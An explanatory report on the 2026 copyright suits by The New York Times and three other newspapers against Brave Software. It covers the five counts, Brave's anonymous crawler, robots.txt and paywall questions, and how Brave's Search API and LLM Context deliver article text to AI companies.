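# The 2026 newspaper lawsuits against Brave Software over AI scraping

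## The two lawsuits and what they claim

On 2 November 2026 The New York Times Company sued Brave Software, the San Francisco company that makes the Brave web browser and Brave Search engine, in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan. A few hours later the publishers of the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News sued Brave in the same court. The newspapers accuse Brave of copying their articles into a search database without permission, supplying the text to artificial intelligence companies and using it in its own AI answers. They also accuse it of helping readers get past paywalls, and of blocking the newspapers' advertisements while selling its own. No court has ruled on these claims.

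The Times suit is *The New York Times Company v. Brave Software*, No. 1:26-cv-09549. The Daily News suit is No. 1:26-cv-09554, and its plaintiffs are Daily News, LP, Chicago Tribune Company, LLC and Orlando Sentinel Communications Company, LLC. Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026) gives both case numbers as Reuters lists them. Brave Software, Inc. is the only defendant in both cases. The newspapers name Anthropic, Perplexity and three other AI companies as Brave's customers but have not sued them in these suits.

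*New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the trade site PPC Land, reports that the two complaints share most of their language and plead the same five claims. Steven Lieberman of the Washington firm Rothwell, Figg, Ernst & Manbeck signed both, and both demand a jury trial. The suits differ most obviously in what the plaintiffs own. The Times sues over its newspaper, its product review site Wirecutter, and its sports publication The Athletic, and it claims more than 10 million registered works. The other three papers count about two million articles between them.

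All four papers were already in court against AI companies. The Times has sued OpenAI and Perplexity, and the other three are plaintiffs in the consolidated copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. Brave differs from those defendants because it is a supplier to AI companies. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *New York Times sues Brave over alleged content scraping* that the allegation that matters most to publishers concerns Brave's position between websites and AI companies.

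### What Brave sells

Brave dates from 2015, and TechCrunch, citing firms that track private investment, puts its total funding at about $250 million. Its free web browser blocks advertisements on the pages people visit and includes a setting called "Paywall blocker" (a paywall restricts an article to paying subscribers). Brave also runs a search engine, and it collects web pages itself, while many smaller search engines rent their results from Google or Microsoft. The search engine's Ask Brave feature answers questions in AI-written text. Through its Search API, Brave sells other companies' software access to its search results, at $5 per 1,000 searches according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). Brave also sells advertising of its own.

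### From a newspaper's site to a chatbot's answer

If the Chicago Tribune publishes an investigation, a search company's crawler will soon visit the page. A crawler is a program that automatically downloads web pages and follows their links to others. The crawler can only read the investigation by copying it onto the company's machines.

The copy then goes into the search index, a database that a search engine builds from crawled pages. Much like the index at the back of a book, it lists the pages where each word occurs, so the search engine doesn't have to reread the web for every search. A search engine usually stores text from the page too, so that it can show extracts in its results. Brave says its index contains over 30 billion pages.

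That afternoon, somebody asks a chatbot from a company other than Brave what the Tribune found. The chatbot uses a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible text in reply. Its training ended months ago, so the training data did not include the article. The chatbot company's software therefore sends a search to Brave through the API (application programming interface), a fixed format that lets one program request data from another without a person looking at a results page. Brave's machines look up the query and return links and text. The chatbot company's software gives the model that text along with the user's question, and the model writes an answer from it.

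This last step is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the software gives the model retrieved text to base its answer on. Grounding does not change the model itself. If the user then asks about something else, the software retrieves different text and no longer uses the Tribune's investigation.

Ask Brave goes through the same stages inside one company. According to Bot Mutiny's description of the Daily News complaint, Ask Brave feeds content from Brave's index to a language model, a method Brave calls "AI Grounding".

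In training, by contrast, a developer processes an enormous amount of text to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. This happens before any user asks a question. Afterwards the model can run without access to the articles, although it may have absorbed a good deal from them and can sometimes reproduce passages. The newspapers allege that AI companies use Brave's index for training, for answering questions, or for both. Brave's marketing gives this allegation some support. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Brave describing the API's most common uses as "training and grounding" some of the biggest language models.

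The distinction matters for the harm the newspapers claim. *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026) describes this harm as a threat to their subscription, advertising and licensing revenue. A grounded answer can give a reader the substance of an article on the day it comes out, and that reader may then have no reason to visit the newspaper's site. Training is linked much more loosely to the loss of any one reader, and the more natural complaint is about an unpaid licence fee.

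### What copyright gives an owner

US copyright law gives the owner of a newspaper article exclusive rights, mainly to reproduce it, adapt it, distribute copies to the public and display it publicly. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. The main exception in most AI cases is fair use, which allows some copying without permission and which courts assess by weighing four factors. Copyright covers an article's wording and the author's selection and arrangement of material, but not facts. Telling a user that the mayor has resigned therefore doesn't infringe the Tribune's copyright, even if the chatbot got the news from a Tribune article.

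The route the investigation described involves several acts of copying relevant to those rights. The crawler's download is a reproduction, and so is the text in the index. When Brave sends text through the API, it makes another copy and arguably distributes it. The chatbot company makes its own copy when it gives the text to its model, and another if it keeps the text for training. The answer the user sees might reproduce the article's sentences, adapt them, or include only the facts.

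Brave makes some of these copies, and its customers make others. Any search engine has to make some of them, while others result only from selling text to AI companies. The newspapers therefore need more than one legal theory.

### The five counts

Lawyers call each separate claim in a complaint a count. A count has its own requirements, and a plaintiff can win on one and lose on the next. By Rijo's account both complaints plead these:

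1. Direct copyright infringement, under section 501 of the Copyright Act: aimed at the search index, and at the copies Brave allegedly delivers through Ask Brave, the Search API and the browser.
2. Contributory copyright infringement: aimed at what Brave supplies to its users and its AI customers, on the theory that it induced and equipped them to infringe.
3. Vicarious copyright infringement: aimed above all at the Search API, on the theory that Brave controls its products and profits from each response.
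4. Circumvention, under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bars getting past technical measures that control access to copyrighted works: aimed at the browser's paywall blocker.
5. Unjust enrichment, a New York state-law claim for money that a defendant cannot in fairness keep: aimed at blocking the publishers' ads in the browser while selling Brave's own.

The direct infringement count is the broadest because it covers every copy the newspapers say Brave made itself. Contributory and vicarious infringement are forms of secondary liability, meaning responsibility for someone else's infringement. To win on those counts, the newspapers have to show that Brave's users or its AI customers infringed, and those customers are not parties to the lawsuits.

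The circumvention and unjust enrichment counts could survive even if Brave's indexing is lawful. The circumvention count concerns bypassing an access barrier, whatever anyone copies afterwards. The newspapers write in each complaint that the unjust enrichment count, which concerns advertising, "does not depend on any copying, reproduction, or distribution" of their articles. Their lawyers presumably included this because federal copyright law displaces equivalent state claims.

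The Times appears to plead all five claims, though early reports differ. Stanciuc, who reviewed the Daily News complaint, lists five claims for the three papers. For the Times, she relies on the legal news service MLex and mentions only copyright and DMCA claims, which would leave out unjust enrichment. Rijo, who had both complaints to compare, reports the same five claims in each and attributes the sentence about not depending on copying to both. His account is the better evidence. It also fits TechCrunch's reading of the Times complaint, relayed by Abu-Fadel, that the Times objects to Brave blocking publishers' ads while selling its own. The two reports may not conflict, since a short summary that mentions copyright and DMCA claims doesn't rule out a fifth claim under state law.

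### Allegations and advocacy

A complaint opens a civil case. It sets out what the plaintiff believes happened, which laws it says the defendant broke, and what it wants from the court. The lawyer who signs it vouches that the factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to once the other side hands over documents. But the plaintiff chose what to include, and nobody has cross-examined its account. If Brave asks the judge to dismiss a count early, the judge will assume for that motion that the alleged facts are true and decide whether they would add up to a violation. If the count survives, the newspapers still have to prove it.

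Reports differ on what the $100 million figure in the newspapers' claims measures. Bot Mutiny quotes the Daily News complaint for the allegation that Brave "has made more than $100 million by copying and reselling publishers' work". Novaknown, citing the newspapers' complaint, gives the same sum as Brave's revenue for all of last year. If $100 million is the company's total revenue, only part of it can have come from reselling publishers' text, because Brave has an advertising business as well as a search business, and the web contains much besides newspapers. Brave's accounts would settle the point, and the newspapers can demand them if the case goes forward.

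The most quoted language in the two complaints describes Brave as "like a burglar that misappropriates the content of publishers" and as an AI "fence", or dealer in stolen goods. The newspapers call the AI companies "knowing receivers of that stolen content". Some press reports attribute the burglar line to the Times and others to the Daily News plaintiffs, while Rijo finds it in both complaints. The Times also calls Brave a "supplier, dealer, and distributor" of stolen content. Law360 used "dealer" in its headline, *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. Its summary mentions only sales for training data, although the complaints also cover the use of content to answer questions.

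Lieberman made the same argument in a statement to the press. "Buying stolen goods secondhand doesn't make them legitimate," he said, and accused Brave of "laundering pirated reporting for the AI industry". Graham James, a spokesperson for the Times, said that Brave had "flouted established copyright law" and ignored the newspaper's repeated requests to stop. Slashdot's *The New York Times Sues Brave Web Browser For AI Scraping* (2026) quotes a longer version of his statement, in which he added that the Times sued "to hold Brave accountable for stealing our content". Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's chief communications officer, responded by telling The Verge that the Times was "overpaying its attorneys and underpaying its journalists".

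The burglar metaphor is advocacy. It assumes that Brave had no right to copy the articles, which the court has to decide and a fair use defence would dispute. American law also doesn't treat infringement simply as theft. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to count bootleg records as stolen goods under a federal statute on stolen property, partly because an infringer doesn't deprive the owner of the work. Infringement is still unlawful, so this distinction would not excuse Brave if it infringed.

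James's remark about repeated requests is more useful than the rest because anyone with the Times's correspondence can check it. It also matters for damages, since a defendant that carried on after a warning can face higher ones.

### The docket since filing

Brave did not immediately respond to Reuters, TechCrunch or The Verge on the day of filing, and Reuters had no details of a lawyer for the company. As of 4 December 2026, the press had not reported an answer to the complaints from Brave, the name of a judge or a schedule. It also had not reported any amended complaints, any order joining the two cases or any move to another court. The court routinely assigns a judge to every new case, so the press has probably just not reported the assignment.

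Brave's silence doesn't mean much yet. A defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to respond after it formally receives the complaint. If it agrees to skip formal delivery, it has 60 days from the plaintiff's request, which would put Brave's deadline in early January 2027 at the soonest. Brave has admitted nothing in the New York cases, so Novaknown's statement that both sides agree on the facts is premature. Brave has defended its search business in California, where it asked a federal court to hold that its indexing and summaries are fair use, as Bloomberg Law's *News Corp., Dow Jones Sued by Browser Seeking to Avoid IP Claims* (2026) reported in May.

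A judge might join the two cases, since judges can join cases that raise common questions and these have the same defendant, lawyer and five counts. Brave might also ask to move them to northern California, where it has its headquarters and where it chose to sue News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal.

That California case will not produce a ruling for the New York court to consider, though such a ruling would not have been binding. Katz (2026), in *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*, reports that News Corp and Brave agreed in a filing of 2 December to dismiss all their claims against each other with prejudice, which means that neither can bring them again. The companies did not disclose the terms. The four newspapers were not part of that agreement, and both of their suits against Brave remain open.

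## How Brave collects pages, and whether a newspaper can refuse

All the copying at issue in the two suits starts with Brave's crawler, and the newspapers object to both how it visits their sites and what it takes. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the Daily News plaintiffs write that Brave "has never disclosed the name of its 'bot'." They argue that a publisher cannot block a crawler it cannot name. Brave acknowledges on its website that the crawler doesn't identify itself, and explains why.

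### How a page gets into the index

Brave's crawler follows links and also gets page addresses from people who use the Brave browser. Brave says on its help page for site owners that the crawler is "partially powered" by the Web Discovery Project, an opt-in browser setting that sends Brave data about users' browsing.

Brave's *What is the Web Discovery Project?* lists what a participating browser sends: a fraction of the addresses the person visits, the time spent on each page, some searches made on other search engines, and metadata such as a page's title. Brave says the browser never sends the content of a page, leaves out pages behind a login, and sends an address only after at least 20 different people have visited it.

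Brave could therefore learn of a Chicago Tribune investigation because enough participants had opened it, but it would still have to visit the page to get the text. If Brave's description is accurate, subscribers' browsers do not pass paid articles to the index. Outsiders can check this in the project's source code, which Brave publishes.

The crawler then requests the page from the newspaper's server, much as a browser would. The server receives the network address (IP address) the request came from and a user agent, a line of text stating what kind of program sent it. Google's main crawler identifies itself there as Googlebot. Any program can send any text, so the line is weak evidence of the sender's identity, and Google warns that other crawlers often copy Googlebot's. Brave says its crawler "does not advertise a differentiated user agent", so its requests presumably look like those of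 an ordinary browser.

What Brave keeps after visiting a page is less clear. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (2025), which opened its first lawsuit against News Corp, Brave said that a search engine analyzes website content and stores "that information" in an index, which could mean a whole article or something less. In its *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026), filed in the second lawsuit, News Corp alleged that Brave stored full copies of News Corp's article pages so that Brave could return whichever extracts it chose. News Corp made this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they infer but can't yet prove.

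Brave's technical descriptions make the inference reasonable. In a post launching a new version of its Search API, Brave explains that for each query it searches the index and then goes through each page's content, "converting raw HTML content into smart chunks". To do this, Brave needs the page's HTML, the code in which a web page arrives, at the time of the query, either from a stored copy or from a fresh visit. But Brave also offers API customers metadata showing when it last fetched a source, which would be little use if it fetched every page anew. A stored copy is therefore likelier, and it would be a lasting reproduction of the article.

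Brave's figure of over 30 billion pages, which the newspapers repeat in their complaints, is probably out of date. Brave used it in August 2025 on a page comparing search APIs, but by 24 February 2026 a Brave blog post referred to "now 40 billion Web pages". Brave's sales listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, AWS's *Brave Search API*, still gave 30 billion in June 2026.

Even if the index held all of the roughly 12 million works that the four newspapers claim, they would make up about 0.03% of 40 billion pages. That share is a poor measure of their value to Brave's customers, because someone asking about yesterday's Chicago city council vote has no use for most of the other pages.

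### robots.txt and noindex

Websites have two standard ways of turning search engines away. One is robots.txt, a text file that a site keeps at a fixed address and that crawlers are supposed to read before anything else. The site writes rules in it under crawlers' names, and, as Google explains, the "User-agent" line determines which crawler a rule applies to. A newspaper that wants to keep out one of Perplexity's crawlers writes:

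```
User-agent: PerplexityBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash covers the whole site. An asterisk in place of a crawler's name applies the rule to every crawler that has no rules of its own, so a site can admit Googlebot and refuse all other crawlers in four lines.

The robots.txt file is only a request, and a program can ignore it. Google says its common crawlers always respect it when they crawl automatically, but the Times has accused Perplexity of ignoring it, according to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*. Whether ignoring the file also counts as circumvention under the DMCA is a separate question.

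The other way is the noindex tag, an instruction sent with the page telling search engines not to list it. Crawlers can still visit a page with this tag, whereas robots.txt keeps them from visiting. Google says a page's address can still appear in search results even if Googlebot is blocked from crawling the page. If a newspaper uses both on the same page, a crawler that obeys robots.txt never sees the noindex tag because it never visits the page.

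Brave tells site owners who want a page delisted to use noindex. The page stays in the index until Brave fetches it again, which the owner can request by submitting the page's address.

### What a crawler without a name leaves a newspaper

In its lawsuit against Perplexity, The New York Times (2025) identified two of the company's crawlers, "PerplexityBot" and "Perplexity-User". A publisher can refuse these crawlers by name in robots.txt and, if they come anyway, show that they ignored an explicit refusal. Publishers cannot refuse Brave this way because they have no crawler name to list.

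Some site owners have tried to block Brave anyway. Directories of web crawlers list a "Bravebot", whose user agent links to Brave's help page. According to Known Agents' *What Is Bravebot?*, 1% of the world's top 1,000 websites, or about ten, block it. But Botcrawl's *Bravebot* advises against treating the name as genuine, because Brave's crawler shows no distinct user agent and anyone could send the Bravebot one, so those sites may be blocking an impostor or no crawler at all.

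Brave doesn't give publishers a crawler name to block. Instead, its rule is not to crawl any page that Googlebot may not crawl. This only partly defers to publishers. If a newspaper admits Googlebot and uses the asterisk in robots.txt to refuse every crawler it hasn't named, the ordinary reading is that the asterisk covers Brave's crawler, which should stay away. Under Brave's rule, the crawler may visit the site because Googlebot may. Brave is open about this, and lists finding out which sites admit only Google's crawler among the purposes of the Web Discovery Project.

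The rule also doesn't account for publishers that allow search but refuse AI. Google lets publishers refuse some of its AI uses by blocking a separate name, Google-Extended, in robots.txt, while staying in its search results. As Brave describes it, the rule depends only on whether a site allows Googlebot, so a newspaper that made this choice would still be open to Brave, which uses its index for both search and AI.

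Novaknown concludes that a newspaper must accept both Google and Brave or neither. This is true if the newspaper relies only on robots.txt. It has other options, but most are expensive.

A newspaper that admits both crawlers loses no search traffic, but Brave can then index any page Googlebot may visit, which is what the newspapers are suing over.

Excluding both should work if Brave keeps to its rule, but the newspaper would then lose Google Search, Google News, Images, Video and the Discover feed, all of which Google says depend on Googlebot. According to Brave's 2025 complaint, Google has nearly 90% of the search market and Brave less than 1%. A publisher that relies on subscriptions and advertising would therefore give up most of its search traffic to keep its pages out of Brave.

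The noindex tag has much the same drawback, because Google obeys it too. A newspaper can't address the tag to Brave alone without a name for Brave's crawler. Adding a separate permission for Google wouldn't help, since Google follows the stricter of two conflicting instructions. The newspaper might get around this by having its server attach noindex to every page it sends out except those going to search crawlers it has verified. Brave says it obeys the tag, and readers wouldn't notice it because browsers ignore it. But the newspaper would have to build and maintain the system, and it would drop out of any small search engine it hadn't exempted. If the cases go forward, Brave's lawyers may well ask whether the newspapers considered this.

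Blocking crawlers by network address is difficult. Google publishes the address ranges its crawlers use, so a website can check whether a visitor calling itself Googlebot is genuine. In a February 2025 letter, News Corp asked Brave for its crawlers' user agents and IP addresses. In the complaint it filed two weeks later, Brave called the letter's requests for information "unduly burdensome". A newspaper would therefore have to work out the addresses itself. It could, for example, show each suspicious visitor a page containing a different invented phrase and then search Brave for the phrases. But this would take staff time, Brave could change its addresses, and blocking a shared address might lock out paying readers.

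A publisher can also ask Brave to stop. According to News Corp, Brave began removing the company's websites from its search results in March 2025, at about the time Brave sued News Corp. Brave can evidently exclude a publisher by its web domain, without relying on a crawler's name. The Times says Brave ignored its repeated requests to stop. If both accounts are true, Brave could have removed the Times's websites too but chose not to. News Corp called the removal temporary and alleged that Brave kept copying its articles from other websites that carried them. Brave and News Corp dropped their claims before any court tested these allegations.

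Copyright law doesn't generally make owners opt out, but a defendant may argue that a publisher who could have blocked a crawler and didn't has implicitly agreed to the copying. A federal court in Nevada accepted a version of this argument in *Field v. Google* (2006), where an author knew how to keep his pages out of Google's stored copies and decided not to. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), the New York court now hearing the Brave cases rejected a similar argument about robots.txt because it would put the burden on the copyright owner. The argument would be even harder for Brave to make, since it gave publishers no crawler name to block and the Times says it told Brave to stop.

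### Why Brave keeps its crawler anonymous

Brave's stated reason is competition. "We must avoid discrimination from websites that allow only Google to crawl them," Brave writes on its help page. This is a real worry for a small search engine. If big websites allow only the crawlers they already depend on, a newcomer's index will have gaps, its users will notice, and the websites will have even less reason to let it in. Brave describes itself as one of only three American companies, alongside Google and Microsoft, to have built search technology at scale.

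News Corp wrote in July 2026 that Brave "masks its web crawlers" so that publishers can't detect or reliably block them, and called the business "theft by a masked intruder". It cites Brave's help page as evidence of the masking, so the companies agree about what the crawler does. News Corp says a lawful search engine crawls in a way that "enables website owners to block access if they so choose".

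News Corp's earlier position weakens the complaint somewhat. The company wrote that Brave Search lacked "crawler transparency" from the start, but that it did not object to the search engine in its original form. It objected after Brave began selling text to AI companies. The anonymity seems to have bothered News Corp mainly because of what Brave later did with the pages.

Brave's reason, fear of discrimination, explains why a search engine might hide its crawler, but not why a publisher can't stay in Brave's search results while refusing the sale of its articles through the API. Brave could offer that choice without identifying its crawler. Google-Extended, for example, is only a name in robots.txt, and no crawler uses it as a user agent. Brave could publish a similar name for the API and check each site's robots.txt for it, though it would presumably lose some of the text its AI customers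 pay for.

### How subscriber articles could reach the index

In March 2025 Brave told the court in California that it "never accesses or indexes content" that a provider places behind a paywall. According to Rijo's report on the complaints, the four newspapers accuse Brave of reproducing paywalled articles through its AI answers. Both statements could be true, depending on how the newspapers' paywalls work.

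Newspapers want their paid articles to rank in Google's results, and Google ranks a page by the text it can read there. Many newspapers therefore let search crawlers read articles that ordinary visitors can't read without paying, as Novaknown explains. Google normally penalizes sites that show its crawler one thing and readers another, but it allows this for paywalled content if the publisher labels the paid section in the page's code.

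How much of an article Brave's crawler receives depends on how the newspaper's paywall works. Some websites send the full text to every visitor and use a script in the browser to cover it with a subscription offer. A crawler that reads only the page's code gets the whole article. Other sites allow each visitor a few free articles a month and keep count with a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. A crawler that discards cookies looks like a new visitor every time.

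With either kind of paywall, Brave could truthfully say that it takes only content "made available to all internet users", as it said in its 2025 complaint, and the newspaper could truthfully say that Brave had reproduced an article for subscribers. Brave would mean by a paywall something that keeps the text from being sent, while the newspaper would mean that it charges for the article. Google's label makes Brave's position harder to defend, however, because any crawler that reads the page's code can also read the label. Brave could therefore have told which passages the publisher was trying to sell.

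With a stricter paywall, the newspaper's server sends the full article only to subscribers and search crawlers, and a preview to everyone else. If the server checks visitors against Google's published addresses, Brave's crawler should get the preview. If it checks only the user agent, any crawler that identifies itself as Googlebot could get the full text. Brave has admitted that its crawler has no distinct user agent, but not that it poses as Googlebot. Novaknown suggests that Brave reaches paywalled pages the same way Google does. If Brave did get articles this way, its statement to the court would be false, because text reserved for subscribers and search engines is not available to all internet users.

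The text could also have come from another site, since newspapers license their articles to other sites and people repost them without permission. Brave's 2025 complaint says in one place that Brave never indexes content that a provider "places behind a paywall", and in another that it never indexes content that a provider "places only behind a paywall". The word "only" may be an accident of drafting, but it would allow Brave to index an article that costs money on the Tribune's site and is free on another. An article might also have been free when Brave fetched it and gone behind the paywall later, with the old copy still in the index.

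The remaining possibility is that Brave's statement was wrong, or has become wrong. Twenty months passed between that filing and the newspapers' suits.

The newspapers hold much of the evidence on this point. In the test Rijo describes, Brave's API returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words of a Times story. The Times's engineers can determine what their server sent non-subscribers at the time. If it sent the whole story, Brave has a simple explanation for how it got the text, though not necessarily a right to sell it. If it sent only two paragraphs and a subscription offer, Brave will have to explain how it got the rest.

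## How article text reaches AI companies and users

Other companies' software requests text from Brave's index through the Search API, and the public gets it in Ask Brave's answers. According to press reports on the complaints, the API returned almost all of a Times story, and Ask Brave reproduced more than 1,200 words of a Chicago Tribune article. Yet in March 2025 Brave told the court in California that its search results never give users the full text of a page. Brave has since changed what it sells, which may partly explain the difference.

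### One request to the Search API

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how Chicago's aldermen voted on the city budget. The chatbot company's software sends Brave a short query, such as "Chicago city council budget vote", with a key that identifies the company's account. The software can also restrict the results, for example to pages less than a day old or from particular websites.

The content Brave returns depends on which of its services the customer uses. The web search service returns roughly what a person would see on a results page, with a link, a title and a snippet for each result. Brave told the California court that a snippet has at most 300 characters, or about 50 words. People using Brave Search got one snippet per website, but a chatbot company could get up to five. Brave called the additional ones "alternate snippets for AI".

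In February 2026 Brave added a service called LLM Context (LLM stands for large language model). For each query, as Brave describes it, the software finds the best pages in the index, splits their content into passages and ranks the passages by how well they address the query. It then returns the top passages. "Search results are for people," Brave writes on its product page. "Brave's LLM Context endpoint is for machines." (An endpoint is an address to which software sends its requests.)

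Brave measures these responses in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Four tokens make roughly three English words. By default, Brave returns up to 8,192 tokens (about 6,000 words) per request, including up to 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words) from a single page. Customers can double the per-page limit. A 1,300-word newspaper article is about 1,700 tokens, so it would fit within the default limit.

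The ranking will often leave out parts of an article. For the question about the budget vote, the software should favour the paragraphs on the vote and might drop those on the mayor's earlier budgets. But the default filter is lenient, and a customer can switch it off to get everything the software extracted, up to the size limit. LLM Context only answers queries, so a customer can't simply name a page and ask for its text. The customer could get close by using the article's headline as the query and limiting the search to the newspaper's site.

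Brave tells developers that the output is suitable for a language model "without need for further scraping". The customer's software therefore doesn't need to visit the newspaper's site, where the newspaper could have blocked it or charged for access.

With a third service, Answers, Brave also runs the language model and returns a finished answer with citations. This appears to be the service Brave launched in August 2025 as AI Grounding, since the prices are identical.

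The table shows how much text each service can return from a single page. The word counts are converted from Brave's character and token limits.

| Service | Period | Text from one page | List price per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra snippets, under the "Data for AI" plans | 2023 to early 2026 | About 250 words | $5 or $9 (October 2025) |
| AI Grounding, now Answers | Since August 2025 | An AI-written answer | $4, plus $5 per million tokens |
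| LLM Context | Since February 2026 | About 3,000 words by default, 6,000 at most | $5 |

Brave still offers extra snippets, now as part of its single search plan. But the maximum amount of text a customer can get from one page with default settings has grown about twelvefold since Brave described its products to the court.

### How long the snippets were

Brave and its critics disagree about how much text the older service returned. Alex Ivanovs, a developer, signed up for the API soon after it launched in May 2023 and wrote about it that July in *The Shady World of Brave Selling Copyrighted Data for AI Training*, on his site Stack Diary. The extra snippets he received ran from 150 to 260 words, according to Search Engine Journal. In its July 2026 counterclaims, News Corp gave the same range and said the API returned up to five such snippets per result.

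Taken literally, that would be as many as 1,300 words from one page, enough for a full-length news story. Brave's figures come to about 250 words for all five snippets together. The accounts would agree if Ivanovs had counted all the snippets from a page as one.

Brave's limit is probably right for that period, at least as a limit on each response, and News Corp's own examples fit it. News Corp reported about 215 words from a New York Post article, 140 from a Barron's article and 120 from a Wall Street Journal article. Five snippets of 300 characters could hold any of these, and the two shorter ones fall below the range that News Corp gave. News Corp may have taken that range from Ivanovs's article, which it cites in its filing, instead of measuring it again. In the filing's introduction, it describes snippets of "up to approximately 250 words", about five times the traditional length.

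Other parts of Brave's account are less convincing. Brave said that a snippet is, on average, less than 1% of its source. A full-length snippet is less than 1% of a text only if the text is longer than 30,000 characters, or about 5,000 words, and few news articles are that long. In the 1,295-word story the Times used for its test, one full-length snippet would be about 4% of the text and five would be about 19%. Brave may have averaged over all kinds of web pages, but such an average is a poor guide to how much of a newspaper article a snippet contains.

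Brave also said that its results never provide the full text of a page. News Corp alleged that before March 2025 the API had reproduced an entire New York Post article "with minimal changes". This could happen with a short article even within Brave's limit, because five snippets can hold all of a 200-word story. Brave and News Corp dropped their claims against each other in December 2026, before any court had tested this allegation.

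### What a customer pays for

At $5 per 1,000 requests, a search costs half a cent. A small developer may pay nothing, because Brave gives each account $5 of free credit a month, enough for 1,000 searches. Brave's customers also include developers outside the large AI companies. Brave said in its LLM Context announcement that more than 200,000 developers had recently signed up through the release of OpenClaw, an AI agent program.

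The largest customers probably pay much less than the list price. News Corp quotes a February 2026 post in which Brave claimed "billions of weekly API calls". Even two billion calls a week at half a cent each would bring in more than $500 million a year, but press reports cited by News Corp put Brave's total revenue at about $100 million. Many of the calls may also be free or come from Brave's own products. The price list therefore can't be used to work out what Anthropic or Perplexity pays.

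Until early 2026, Brave's prices depended on how the customer planned to use the text. In October 2025, it listed plans at $5 and $9 per 1,000 requests that included "rights to use data for AI inference". Inference is when a model produces an answer, so these plans covered grounding. Plans with storage rights, which let customers keep what they received, cost $26 and $45, about five times as much.

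Storage matters because a company training a model has to collect text and keep it at least until the training is finished, whereas a company can ground an answer in an article and then delete the text. News Corp quotes Brave as once offering premium customers the right to "[c]ache/store data to train AI models". By October 2025, Brave's price list described the storage plans as suited to caching and offline applications.

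Brave no longer lists a storage plan. In November 2026 it offered Search at $5 and Answers at $4 plus token charges, with custom terms for large customers. The June 2026 listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace still included storage rights in the "Data for AI" plan, and AWS connected those rights with training. The listing could be left over from the old plans. Whether a large AI company may keep the text today depends on its contract with Brave, and the newspapers will certainly ask for those contracts if the cases go forward.

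### Ivanovs's objection and Brave's answer

Ivanovs objected to these rights as well as to the length of the snippets. He wrote that Brave let customers take in copyrighted material "to which they also assign you 'rights.'" Plagiarism Today's *Is Brave Selling Your Site’s Content to Train AIs?* explained in 2023 that one pricing tier at the time allowed customers to train AI systems on the output.

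Josep Pujol, Brave's head of search, replied that Ivanovs had misunderstood what Brave was selling. He said Brave Search had the right to charge for its output and to set terms for using it. According to News Corp, he added that these were "not rights to content, copyrighted or not". He also said that Brave always attributes the data to the URL it came from.

Pujol's answer addresses the charge that Brave sold rights it didn't own. A company can set conditions on the use of its own service, much as a library can forbid photography without owning the copyright in its books. But on his account, a customer that paid five times the normal price for storage got only Brave's permission to keep the text, not the newspaper's, and would have to rely on fair use or some other defence. The answer also leaves open whether Brave itself may copy the text and deliver it for money. Naming the source doesn't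 settle that, because under US law it doesn't replace permission.

### The Times's test

According to Rijo's account of the complaints, the Times tested the API on one of its own stories and got back 1,291 of the story's 1,295 words, or 99.7%. The count alone doesn't show which of Brave's services the Times used, what query it sent, how many requests it made or when it ran the test, and those details strongly affect what the result proves.

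If the Times used extra snippets under the limits Brave described in 2025, it would have needed at least six requests, each returning a different part of the story, and someone would then have had to combine them. This would show that a determined customer can rebuild an article, but a chatbot company has little reason to do so when answering an ordinary question.

One LLM Context request could have returned the whole story. It would have used less than half of the default allowance for a single page and about a fifth of the allowance for the whole response.

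LLM Context seems the more likely explanation. A program that picks passages by relevance tends to drop whole sentences or paragraphs, so a gap of only four words suggests that it kept everything. However, a tester who combined many responses could get the same total. There is also some evidence that the newspapers are targeting this service. *Three US news publishers accuse Brave of unlawfully scraping* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes an analysis according to which the Daily News complaint cites Brave's descriptions of LLM Context. ChatGPT wrote the analysis, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the two complaints share most of their language and Brave promotes the service heavily.

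If the Times did use LLM Context, its result doesn't contradict what Brave told the California court about snippets, because Brave made that statement in March 2025, eleven months before it launched the service. The statement might have been accurate then, except for short articles like the one News Corp described, but it may not describe what Brave sells now. Brave could hardly repeat it in New York without explaining how LLM Context fits.

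The gap is harder for Brave to explain if the Times used extra snippets and needed only one or two requests. In that case, either the 300-character limit was wrong or Brave had dropped it without renaming the product.

Repeating the test may not settle the matter. According to its documentation, Brave replaced the software that extracts passages for LLM Context on 31 July 2026, and it has since retired the earlier version. If the Times ran its test before then, anyone who sends the same query today will be testing different software. The original result could be reproduced and checked only if the Times saved the full response and the settings it used, and Brave kept the old program.

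Before the Times sued, News Corp made a related allegation in its July 2026 counterclaims. It wrote that Brave was delivering copyrighted content from The New York Times and The Washington Post through extra snippets and AI-written answers. This is also one side's account, since News Corp was Brave's opponent in court, but News Corp had no stake in the Times's articles.

### Which AI companies buy the text

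According to Stanciuc, both complaints name the same five customers: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine; the French developer Mistral; xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot; and the Canadian developer Cohere. Brave itself listed three of them, Cohere, Mistral and Perplexity, in its 2025 complaint as companies "coming to Brave" for search. It also listed You.com, which the newspapers apparently don't name.

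Anthropic's use of Brave became known in March 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer, reported in *Anthropic Trust Center* that Anthropic had added Brave Search to its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle data on its behalf. Willison then asked Claude to search for pelican facts. The ten results Claude cited exactly matched Brave's results for the query Claude had used.

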